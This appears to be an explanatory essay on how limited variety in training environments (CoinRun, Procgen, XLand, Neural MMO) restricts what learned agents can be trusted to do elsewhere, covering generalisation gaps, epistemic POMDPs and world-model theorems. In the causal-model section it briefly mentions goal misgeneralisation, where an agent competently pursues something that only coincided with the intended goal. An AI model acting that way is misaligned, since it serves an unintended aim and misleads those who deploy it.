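# How the variety of a training environment limits what a learned agent can be trusted to do outside it

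## Agents, environments and what counts as variety

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes and acts. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a language model that opens files, runs commands and reads the results. Developers mostly train agents in constructed worlds such as games, simulators and mock websites. One reason is that the usual methods often learn too slowly and too dangerously to start from nothing in the real world (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Developers then use the trained agent somewhere else. Whether it remains competent there depends a good deal on what varied in its training world, which may have varied enormously in one respect and not at all in another.

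### The loop of trial and error

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game that shows how training works. A character starts at the far left of a two-dimensional course, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of which move, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is a fixed number of points for reaching the coin. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time after 1,000 time steps. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a set-up in which the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, chooses among seven actions and gets 10 points for the coin.

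An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an image. Here the policy is a neural network, and before training its choices are mostly random. Occasionally the character reaches the coin by chance. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actions that led there more likely, so the next episode starts with a slightly better policy. This process is called reinforcement learning (RL), and it takes a lot of trial and error. Cobbe and colleagues trained their basic agents for 256 million time steps each.

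Everything on the other side of the loop is the environment. Researchers usually write it down as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the possible states, S;
- the available actions, A;
- a reward function, R;
- a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken action a in state s;
- a distribution over starting states, p(s₀).

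"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In CoinRun, the transition function T covers running, jumping and dying, and the reward function R gives a reward only at the coin. If the agent sees only part of the state, the list also includes an observation function. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the total reward over an episode.

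With various additions, this recipe produced a run of famous results. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, recount the AI company DeepMind's part in them. Its Deep Q-Network learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels, without game-specific engineering. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sae Dol at Go in 2016, and AlphaZero later mastered chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a very high human rank, though this is a weaker claim than superhuman play. Although one algorithm could learn many games, each training run produced a policy for only one, so none of these systems was a general player. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero trained separately on each game and could not learn another without repeating the whole process, and that the same was true of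 the successes at Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

### Many levels, one game

A level is one instance of an environment, such as one course in CoinRun, or one starting position or office task in other environments. A program called the level generator builds each CoinRun course from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same course. There are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

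Such a family of levels is formally called a contextual Markov decision process, or contextual decision process for short. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) define it by splitting the state into two parts, s = (c, s′). The context c stays constant for the whole episode, while the sub-state s′ changes as the agent acts. In CoinRun, the seed is the context, and the sub-state includes the positions of the character and the moving obstacles. Kirk and colleagues give medical treatment as another example. Each patient is a context because patients react differently to the same drug, so a system that treats a new patient faces a new context.

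At the start of each training episode, the environment draws a context from a limited subset, C_train, so the agent learns only from those contexts. Evaluation measures the policy's expected return over all contexts, C, most of which the agent may never have encountered. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI that includes CoinRun, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested across the full range of levels.

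The definition does not limit how far two contexts may differ. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is possible to construct a contextual decision process in which an agent cannot succeed on new contexts without prior knowledge of them, so generalising depends on a further assumption about what the training contexts share with the rest. This is why it is necessary to specify what varies between contexts.

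### Five kinds of variety

Kirk and colleagues sort the variation in 55 research environments into four types: starting state, observation, dynamics and reward. They assume a fixed set of actions and exclude problems in which the novelty comes from other players. Changes in available actions and other players also belong in the classification, because a deployed agent encounters new tools and new people. Starting state and observation can form one type, since changing them doesn't change the environment's rules. This gives five types: appearance and layout, rules and physics, tasks and goals, other players, and available actions.

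Appearance and layout are the easiest things to vary. Of the 55 environments, 42 varied the starting state and 29 varied what the agent sees, while 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to engineering, since rearranging or repainting objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. CoinRun is the extreme case, with billions of courses but only one set of rules, one goal and no other players. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates environments in three layers: core rules, what the agent may observe, and a "skin" that turns the observation into text or pictures. Two environments with different skins can look unrelated but play identically. For an agent that works in text, wording is part of the appearance, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026),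 a survey, warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns when their environments are too alike. The survey recommends coverage that is "broad and non-redundant", but even a large number of levels can be redundant.

Rules and physics can vary while the goal stays the same. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) studies cases where the effects of actions change from context to context but the reward function and the set of actions do not. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) applies a single policy to 100 vehicles it did not drive in training. The vehicles vary widely in handling, but the task is always racing. The rules that vary need not be physical. In 8 of the 36 AutoEnv environments, the descriptions contradict the rules, so that poison restores health and water reduces it, and the agent can discover this only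 by acting.

The goal can change while the rest of the environment stays the same. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) observes that one maze can host several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors and avoiding the traps. The largest early attempt at this sort of variety was XLand, a three-dimensional world that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). They made goals by joining simple relations ("hold a purple sphere", "be near a yellow sphere", "do not see the opponent") with *and* and *or*. By DeepMind's count, the last generation of agents played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 different worlds. The goals and layouts varied widely, but in every game the players had the same controls and moved in the same way, and objects had similar physical properties.

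XLand also varies the other players. Each task consists of a world, a game and the co-players' policies, because hiding from a careless seeker and hiding from a good one are different problems. A program that learns Go by playing itself faces a changing opponent but little other variety, since the board stays the same. Neural MMO, a research environment in the style of massively multiplayer online games, puts many agents into one shared world. Variety in opponents has some benefit. Stooke and colleagues cite earlier game agents that remained robust against opponents absent from training, including top professionals. But they add that those agents' goals stayed the same between training and test, and that departing from those goals could lead to "catastrophic failure".

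Variety in the available actions is the easiest kind to overlook, because in most games the buttons never change. For language models that use tools, the available actions change constantly. In the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) count the action interface (the tools, commands and software connections available to the agent) among the rules that define an environment, and they describe generators that produce new environments by altering it. An environment can have nearly endless content and still offer little variety in actions, since thousands of web tasks may all use the same few operations. Even the AutoEnv collection, which is designed to vary the rules, averages about six actions per environment.

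### A fresh level or a different kind of world

The training distribution is the range of levels, rules, tasks and other players that the agent met in training, together with how often each occurred. A CoinRun level generated from a seed not used in training is a new sample from that distribution. CoinRun with gravity reversed, or with a rival racing for the coin, is out-of-distribution because it differs in kind from what the agent met in training. People say that an agent "generalises" when it succeeds in either case, but the claim is much stronger in the second.

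Some cases fall in between, especially where the thing that varies is a quantity. For this reason, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* uses three sets of contexts: training contexts, new values inside the training range, and values outside it. If a robot trained on floors of low to medium friction, an untried value within that range tests interpolation, and an icy or sticky floor tests extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues add a case where each factor is familiar but the combination is new. For example, a car trained on wet roads by day and dry roads by night might meet a wet road at night. The label "out-of-distribution" is therefore not very informative by itself. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* applies it to a withheld subset of contexts, so a reader has to check which contexts the researchers withheld and how far those are from the ones used for training.

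In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues instead treat goals, constraints and starting conditions as properties of a task, and count an environment as new only if the actions, dynamics, observations or feedback change. By this definition, all of CoinRun's levels are one environment. To measure the difference between two environments, they propose running the same set of probing policies in both, recording every observation, action and feedback signal over a fixed number of steps, and comparing the probabilities of the resulting records. The distance is the largest discrepancy that any probing policy produces. If it is zero, the two environments count as the same for the agent under those probes, however different their code is.

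This helps avoid counting rewritten copies as variety, but the result depends on which policies are used as probes. Policies that never jump, for example, will not reveal a change in gravity. A change in appearance alone also alters the observations, so a large distance does not show that the rules differ.

### What a score is a score of

To find out whether an agent has learned more than its training levels, researchers keep some levels back and run a held-out test on them. The generalisation gap is the difference:

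gap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, held-out levels)

where R is the policy's average return over the levels named. Suppose an agent collects the coin on 95% of its training levels and on 70% of the held-out ones. Its gap is 25 percentage points, and some of what looked like skill was familiarity with particular courses. Such gaps can be dramatic. Cobbe and colleagues write that agents which have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail catastrophically on the eleventh.

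The gap can mislead when reported alone. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, because it is equally bad everywhere, and that the size of the gap means little if rewards on the training and test sets are not comparable. An easier test set can also shrink the gap. They recommend reporting it alongside the held-out score. They also think it is useful where assurance matters more than average performance. Someone might reasonably prefer an agent with a lower score and a smaller gap, because its performance in use is less likely to differ from what the developers saw. The gap still covers only the contexts in the test. In CoinRun, the same generator produces the training and test levels, so a small gap is evidence about other levels from that generator, but not about levels with reversed gravity.

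Even when researchers hold out levels carefully, the score may not measure the ability they intend it to. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, which deals with things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of the paper's examples shows how restricted variety weakens validity. The AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

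One way to check validity is to compare tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If CoinRun measures navigation, agents that do well at it should also tend to do well in mazes. If they don't, the score measures only skill at CoinRun, and even a tiny generalisation gap would not show that it measures navigation.

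Anyone deciding whether to use an agent has to judge what it can be trusted to do in one environment from its score in another. Moufarek and Bolton remark that the real world does not come with scores and rule books, so this judgement has to rest on a comparison of the two environments. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose context includes the city, the weather, the light, the road surface and the destination. Its developers may be able to train it only in certain cities or in restricted weather. If the car does well on unfamiliar streets in a dry, sunny city, that is a reason to trust it on more dry, sunny streets in that city. The result does not justify the same trust in snow, which changes both the view and the grip of the tyres, because none of the runs behind the score took place in snow.

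## Why limited variety leaves later behaviour undetermined

When the self-driving car trained in the dry, sunny city reaches snow, its behaviour depends on whatever its network happened to learn on dry roads. Two cars with identical scores in the sunny city might handle a snowy road quite differently, and nobody could tell from the scores how each would behave.

The problem is fairly obvious for snow. It also arises, less obviously, on new levels from the training generator, where the rules are familiar and the agent can see everything it needs.

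### A zookeeper with a map

Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that feeds otters. It trains in a limited set of zoos, then has to find and enter the otter enclosure at a new zoo. It can peek through the windows of the habitats, which works in 95% of zoos, old or new, or it can look at an image of a hand-drawn map that marks the enclosure unambiguously. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, but it will misread some maps in new zoos. Ghosh and colleagues do not say how many, so suppose it reads 80% of them correctly.

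| Strategy | Success in training zoos | Success in new zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Peek through windows | 95% | 95% |
| Read the map | 100% | 80% (invented figure) |

Training can only use rewards from the training zoos, where reading the map earns more than peeking, so it produces a robot that reads the map. In new zoos, that robot does 15 percentage points worse than one that peeks. The argument does not depend on the 80% figure, because training picks the worse policy whenever the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. Adding more training zoos would eventually fix the problem, because the robot would learn to read maps in general.

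The task in the new zoo counts as fully observed because the map is in plain view and contains the answer. But a robot that cannot read the map is hardly better off than a robot without one. Its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from having seen too little and not from chance in the world.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. In an epistemic POMDP, the unseen part is which world the agent is in. The model starts with a prior, P(M), which assigns a probability to each world, or decision process M, that the agent might be facing. Training supplies evidence D about how the training contexts behaved and what they rewarded. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, P(M | D), which spreads the probability over the worlds still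 compatible with the evidence. Each episode begins with a random draw of one world from the posterior. The agent acts in that world until the episode ends, without learning which one it is.

Their Proposition 5.1 links this construction to the test. If the true world really was a draw from the prior, then

J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in world M, and J_epistemic(π) is its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The right-hand side is the return one should expect at test time, given what happened in training. The proof is short, since the equation follows directly from the definitions. Its use is that it identifies the right problem to solve. The best policy for new contexts is the best policy for an agent that does not know which world it is in, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy in the training levels and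 treats them as the whole world.

### Guessing the same wrong answer forever

Ghosh and colleagues showed the difference in an experiment with FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode without a penalty. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and tries again with the same picture.

In one experiment, an agent trained with the Deep Q-Network algorithm had to label pictures. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step. Two modified agents did better on new pictures, although all three had performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried each label in turn, starting with the one it was most confident in. The three performed equally well in training because a well-trained agent labels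 its training pictures correctly at the first attempt, so its behaviour after a mistake has no effect on its training reward.

Suppose the evidence leaves an 80% chance that a picture shows a boot and a 20% chance that it shows a trainer, and that an agent keeps guessing until it is right or has made 20 guesses. An agent that always says "boot" makes no mistakes when the picture shows a boot and 20 when it shows a trainer, an average of 4. An agent that says "boot" and then "trainer" averages 0.2 mistakes. If each picture allowed only one guess, as in ordinary image classification, both agents would be right 80% of the time and no other rule would do better. The extra difficulty comes from acting repeatedly in a situation that the agent has misjudged.

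Elimination requires memory. If an agent has none and later mistakes count as much as early ones, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best rule is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the *square roots* of the labels' probabilities. In the invented case, the agent would say "boot" two times in three and "trainer" one time in three. The expected number of mistakes is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 (ignoring the limit of 20 guesses, which hardly changes the result). This is worse than elimination but much better than repeating one answer. However, Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on where the agent is uncertain. A good maze-solver would act decisively in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random only in unfamiliar ones.

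### How bad the mistake can be

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be best in nearly all the worlds compatible with training and still do badly on average. To put numbers on their construction, suppose there is a 99% chance that pressing a switch earns 1 point per step and a 1% chance that it loses 199. Always pressing is the best policy in 99% of cases, yet its expected reward is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step. Deciding by coin toss whether to press has an expected reward of −0.5 per step, and never pressing has an expected reward of 0.

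In another construction, an agent that is unsure which world it is in does best with a policy that is not optimal in any single world. Pressing one switch earns 1 point and pressing another loses 2, but the agent does not know which is which. If it also has no memory, its best policy is to press neither, although an agent that knew the facts would press the one that earns a point. Peeking in the zoo is similar, since it is the second-best choice in every training zoo. Training that rewards only the best performance in known worlds will tend to remove such cautious behaviour.

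These existence proofs do not show how often real agents fail in this way. If a single policy is best in every world compatible with the evidence, the uncertainty does no harm. Ghosh and colleagues trained agents on four Procgen games, using the usual 200 training levels, to compare PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with their own method, LEEP. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. On unseen levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish.

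The most striking result came from Maze with only 50 training levels, where the PPO agent's return on unseen mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. So the problem occurs in practice and can be severe. But Ghosh and colleagues chose those four games because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them, so their results are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Part of LEEP's advantage also came from using several policies, since an ensemble without the penalty improved on PPO too, though by less.

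Proposition 5.1 also requires that the prior gave the true world a reasonable probability, a condition that matters more as the new setting gets stranger. This is easy to accept for another zoo much like the last thirty. But evidence from dry roads hardly narrows the possibilities for snow, so the answer there depends almost entirely on the prior. In a trained network, the closest thing to a prior is the tendencies it got from its architecture and earlier training, which nobody can inspect directly.

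### What an agent must learn to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent able to cope with changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

A causal model consists of a graph G, whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, and probabilities P for each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it gives the results of *interventions*, which are changes imposed from outside. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause a storm, even though a falling barometer predicts one. Richens and Everitt consider "local" interventions, which set or alter a variable without regard to the others, such as moving an object in an image, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which intervention has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret, δ, is the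 expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy.

Their three theorems are as follows:

- **Theorem 1.** Given the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, one can reconstruct the causal model exactly, for all the variables that influence the utility.
- **Theorem 2.** If the policies have regret of at most δ, one can reconstruct an approximate model P′. Its error satisfies |P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly in δ while δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstructed graph.
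- **Theorem 3.** In the other direction, an approximate causal model with a small error ε is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε.

The first two hold for "almost all" environments, which excludes only finely tuned exceptions.

The proof uses only the agent's behaviour, and works by finding the points at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly saying whether a pump is running. Turning on a switch starts the pump with some probability p. An experimenter announces that she will turn the switch on with probability q and otherwise hold the pump still. The pump then runs with probability q × p, so the best answer changes from "stopped" to "running" when q × p passes one half. If an agent that gives the best answer for every value of q changes its answer at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The agent's policy therefore encodes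 the value of p, whether or not anyone designed the agent to estimate it.

Ordinary observations often cannot settle which variable causes which. If the switch and the pump were always on or off together in training, the switch might control the pump, or the pump might trip the switch. Both models fit every training episode, and their predictions differ only when somebody turns the switch by hand. Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data cannot identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot generalise across the shifts their theorems cover. More episodes of the same kind would not help. The agent would need episodes in which someone intervened, or a built-in assumption that happened to be right. When the same ambiguity concerns the goal, it can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but pursues something that only coincided with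 the intended goal in training.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the underlying diseases and how those diseases produce the symptoms she sees. A medical AI that matched her performance would need similar knowledge.

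The conclusion is strong partly because it assumes that the agent does well under *all* local interventions on *all* the environment's variables, which few real jobs require. A delivery robot may need to cope with rain and crowds, but not with every other possible change. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply a less complete causal model, but the theorems do not establish how much less complete.

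Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This assumption fits classification and diagnosis but excludes Markov decision processes, so the proofs do not cover CoinRun, Go or driving. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to these cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorems also keep the utility function fixed, so they apply to an agent pursuing the same goal in a changed environment, not one given a new goal.

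### New goals in the same world

In a follow-up, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address both of those cases by studying agents whose actions change the environment and who receive many different goals. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a sequence of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. They call an agent competent up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

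They prove that the policy of any such agent determines an approximate model of the environment's transition function. If P is one of the true transition probabilities and P̂ is the estimate of it, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again relies on forced choices. For example, a robot gripper holds an object with unknown probability p. The robot's goal is either to press the left button and then have at most k of its next n grips hold, or to press the right button and then have more than k hold. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome, so p can be estimated from the value of k at which it switches buttons.

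For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.24 if the agent can manage goals of depth 11, which is nearly useless, and at most about 0.024 if it can manage goals of depth 1,001. At depth 1 the formula gives no bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything about the transitions from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Success at one-step tasks therefore shows very little about what an agent has learned of how its world works.

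Even capable agents can misjudge rare events. For a transition whose true probability is 0.001, the same formula allows an error of about 0.0015 at depth 1,001. So an agent could meet the competence condition while acting as if that transition were impossible, which is worrying if the transition is a brake failure.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transitions with low average error when the agents performed well on average at deep goals. The result therefore seems less fragile than its assumptions suggest, at least in environments this small.

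Their paper's comparison of the two results shows that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment. An agent can plan for any goal if it has the right transition probabilities, but those probabilities generally do not show which of two variables that change together influences the other. That matters when an intervention changes one of them. In XLand, the goals varied widely but the controls and physics hardly did, so success on new goals is evidence that the agents learned how that world works. It does not establish what they would do in a world that worked differently.

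The theorem also assumed that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, though for agents that act at random the proof requires δ to be below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes good performance on average rather than on every goal, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. He also notes that no theorem can show an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

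An agent's success at a single goal gives little information about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that an optimal policy for one reward function carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if the observer initially knows nothing about that environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The same environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, each of which could take any value from 0 to 1, so a perfect score at one task is compatible with a vast range of environments.

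Requiring a complete world model may not help people who have to approve an agent for use, since no agent will have one. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect a general agent to know its world everywhere. It proposes identifying which transitions a given set of goals depends on, then certifying that the agent has learned them. This seems a sensible way to use the theory, but someone must know in advance which transitions matter, and that is hardest to know where training had the least variety.

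### Whether training environments reward general ability

The theorems establish what a robust agent must have learned, but not that training will produce one. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Richard Ngo (2020) asks which environments would push a learning system towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the kind of broad ability that lets people do mathematics even though they did not evolve to do it.

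He pictures training as a descent through a landscape in which height stands for error on the training task. We can ask how much lower generally intelligent systems lie than narrow ones, and whether the slopes lead to them or to a nearer hollow where a narrow skill is good enough. The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments have slopes that lead to general intelligence. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many separate tasks, and that most training gets stuck in a hollow.

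Ngo cites the history of the field in support of the hard paths hypothesis. Researchers once expected that chess, Go and StarCraft would require general intelligence. Each time, training on the game produced a system that was good at the game and at nothing else. He thinks this happened because training measures performance on the tasks it contains, so developers have no principled way to reward a system for *how* it solves them, and in particular for solving them in a way that would carry over to very different tasks. Developers can add tasks, but they will never cover the full range they care about.

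Evolution produced general intelligence without anyone designing the environment, but Ngo considers this weak evidence that design is unnecessary, because only creatures whose environment produced intelligence are around to ask the question. He suggests imagining that other animals had as many neurons as we do, with no added weight or energy use, and a hundred million years to evolve. He doubts that most of them would ever reach advanced mathematics, since some are too solitary to benefit much from language and others could not use complex tools. If flexible tool use mattered for human intelligence, simulations may be poor substitutes for the natural environment, since Ngo judged even the best video games far from supporting it.

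In the comments under the post, one commenter argued that environments were not what held the field back. The commenter said that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a simulator, and that agents did poorly on Procgen even though it could generate unlimited levels. Ngo accepted that his claim was much weaker as a description of 2020, but he was concerned with the coming decades. As a test, he asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years ahead. Procgen is also weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited levels of one game vary the layout and appearance, while the hard paths hypothesis is about the kind of task an environment rewards.

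The other reply pointed to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which had picked up a wide range of human concepts by learning to predict text. The commenter thought its architecture was now limiting it, and that a better design trained on the same text might become an AGI. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking the environment mattered less than he had supposed. He still thought it plausible that training on text alone would level off before it produced real reasoning.

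Since then, language models have learned to solve hard mathematical problems and carry out long programming tasks. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hard paths hypothesis, on which broad ability would need something like the social and physical pressures of human evolution. Predicting written text turned out to be a good enough start. Developers then added reinforcement learning, first on tasks with checkable answers and later in environments where the models use tools. The gains in reasoning owe a good deal to that change in what training rewarded, which fits Ngo's view that the content of a system's abilities comes mostly from its environment. Researchers such as Zhang, Kong and colleagues now argue that the supply of varied environments is a limit on progress, as Ngo predicted.

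GPT-3's broad ability is not evidence that a narrow environment can produce broad ability, because GPT-3 learned from text that covers nearly every subject people write about. It suggests instead that text was an easily obtained source of variety that game-based research had not been using.

Even if the easy paths hypothesis is right, it is about ability, which the zookeeper robot did not lack. The robot could peek through windows, but training in a few zoos taught it to use the map instead. A language-model agent may also have several ways of doing a job. If two of them succeeded equally often in training, the agent's broad ability does not determine which one it will use where only one works.

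## What a game or MMO-like world lets an agent do

Two methods that worked equally well in training may perform differently elsewhere, and nobody can list all the settings where this would happen. It is much easier to compare what the training world contained with what a new setting contains, and this is the first step in judging whether to trust an agent there. The comparison requires no access to the agent's network, and for a game most of the information is in the documentation.

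### Six questions about a world

The inventory consists of six questions:

1. Which actions exist? These include everything the agent can send into the world, whether button presses, market orders, lines of code or messages to people.
2. Which consequences can the rules represent? If a game stores only health, position and possessions, an agent in it cannot offend a customer or break a promise, because the program has nowhere to record that this happened.
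3. Who sets the goal, and how do they score it? A game designer usually writes a formula in advance. A client may explain badly what she wants, change her mind halfway and judge the result by reading it.
4. Does the world reset? If the effects of every mistake disappear at the next episode, training gives the agent little reason to treat any mistake as permanent.
5. Do the rules change? They may change during an episode, between episodes or never.
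6. Can other parties surprise the agent? These may be people, scripted characters or other agents. It matters whether they have aims of their own and whether they can do things the designer did not write in.

The order matters because the early answers limit the later ones. A chess program's opponent can play an unexpected move but cannot bribe the referee, because the game has no such action. Nobody can write a scoring formula that rewards honesty if the world does not record whether statements are true.

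CoinRun gives an agent seven actions, which affect only the character's position, its survival and the coin. There is one fixed reward, the game resets after every attempt, and there are no rule changes or other players. If an agent trained in this game were used to answer customers' emails, it would have to deal with customers who can lie, promises that the company must keep and a refund policy that changes. Nothing in the game matches any of these. The agent might still cope with them, but its score in the game is no evidence that it will.

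### Why counting legal moves misleads

A single number, such as the count of legal moves, can't replace the inventory. In CoinRun, seven actions and up to 1,000 steps allow 7¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of button presses, or about 10⁸⁴⁵, but every one of them ends with the character at the coin, dead or out of time. The number is so large because it counts sequences separately even when they differ only in how the character jumps on the spot.

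The number of actions also depends on how a programmer divides up the controls. Selling a sword for anything from 1 to 100 coins could be one action with a price attached or 100 separate actions, and the game would play the same either way.

A few controls can also allow a great deal of freedom. Moufarek and Bolton describe SIMA, DeepMind's game-playing agent, as looking at the screen and using an ordinary keyboard and mouse. People use a keyboard's hundred or so keys to sign contracts, move money and resign from their jobs, but in Valheim, one of the games SIMA plays, the same keys affect only the game.

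Freedom of action is better understood as the number of *meaningfully different* things a world lets an agent do, including things its designer did not foresee. Two actions differ meaningfully if somebody affected by them would care which one the agent took. Sensible people might disagree about which actions meet this test. For most purposes, a hundred asking prices for a sword probably amount to three choices: too low, about right and too high.

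Players combine a game's rules in ways its designers never planned, but the results still consist of things the program can store. A real shopkeeper, by contrast, can write to a supplier and propose an arrangement that neither had thought of before.

### Neural MMO 2.0

The inventory is more useful for a world that looks rich, such as Neural MMO. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) states that few if any other environments available to researchers match Neural MMO's scope.

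In the standard setting, 128 agents share a generated map with scripted characters, some friendlier than others. An agent must find food and water to stay alive. It can fight at close range, at a distance or by magic, and each style is a profession in which it can improve. Five more professions are for gathering: herbalism, fishing, prospecting, carving and alchemy. Agents use tools to gather resources, turn the resources into weapons and other items, and use the weapons to defeat enemies, who yield armour and more tools. The game has 16 types of item in 10 quality levels, and agents can trade them on a game-wide market.

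The consequences that the rules represent follow from that list. Agents gain and lose health, skills and possessions, and they can die.

Researchers set the goals with *predicates*, which are small functions that inspect the game and return a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent has met the condition. Values in between let researchers reward partial progress. The game has 25 built-in predicates, and users can combine them into tasks or write their own. Suárez and colleagues give the example of FullyArmed, which requires a certain number of team members to have a hat, a top, a bottom, a weapon and ammunition of a given level. They expect this to take several minutes of play. If each member must also specialise in one style of combat, the team needs to coordinate all eight professions.

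This system lets a user base a reward on any variable the game stores, but not on anything it doesn't store. A researcher could reward an agent for selling ten potions, but to reward it for selling them to the agents who needed them most, she would first have to define need in terms of health, food and possessions.

Neural MMO varies a lot in layout, tasks and other players, but very little in rules or available actions. The map, scripted characters and resources change each round. The mechanics stay the same, and version 2.0 added no new ones. Most of the surprises come from the other agents. In the competition that Suárez and colleagues were running in 2023, an entrant controlled 8 of the 128 agents and tried to complete more tasks than the rest. The other agents might attack, reach the food first or buy up useful equipment, but they chose from the same actions as everyone else.

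### What the competitors' agents left unused

Agents may use only a small part of what a game lets them do. Two competitions on earlier versions of Neural MMO in 2022 attracted more than 3,500 submissions from over 1,200 users. Suárez and colleagues report that even the top entries in the more recent one did not learn to use all of the game's systems. Agents on the same team also specialised very little, although the game's professions gave them plenty of opportunity to do so.

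Suárez and colleagues think the goal was probably the cause. Earlier versions rewarded agents for surviving, an aim so broad that it "invariably promotes dominant strategies". If one way of staying alive works better than the rest, agents will learn it in training and have no reason to learn anything else. A game with eight professions and a market can then provide hardly more practice than a game without them.

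They did not test this explanation against others. The training methods may have been too weak for agents to learn how the professions fit together, in which case a better goal would help less than they hoped. Their remedy was to introduce the task system and redefine good performance as the ability to carry out unfamiliar tasks. This should make agents use whatever the tasks require, but agents may still ignore any system that no task requires.

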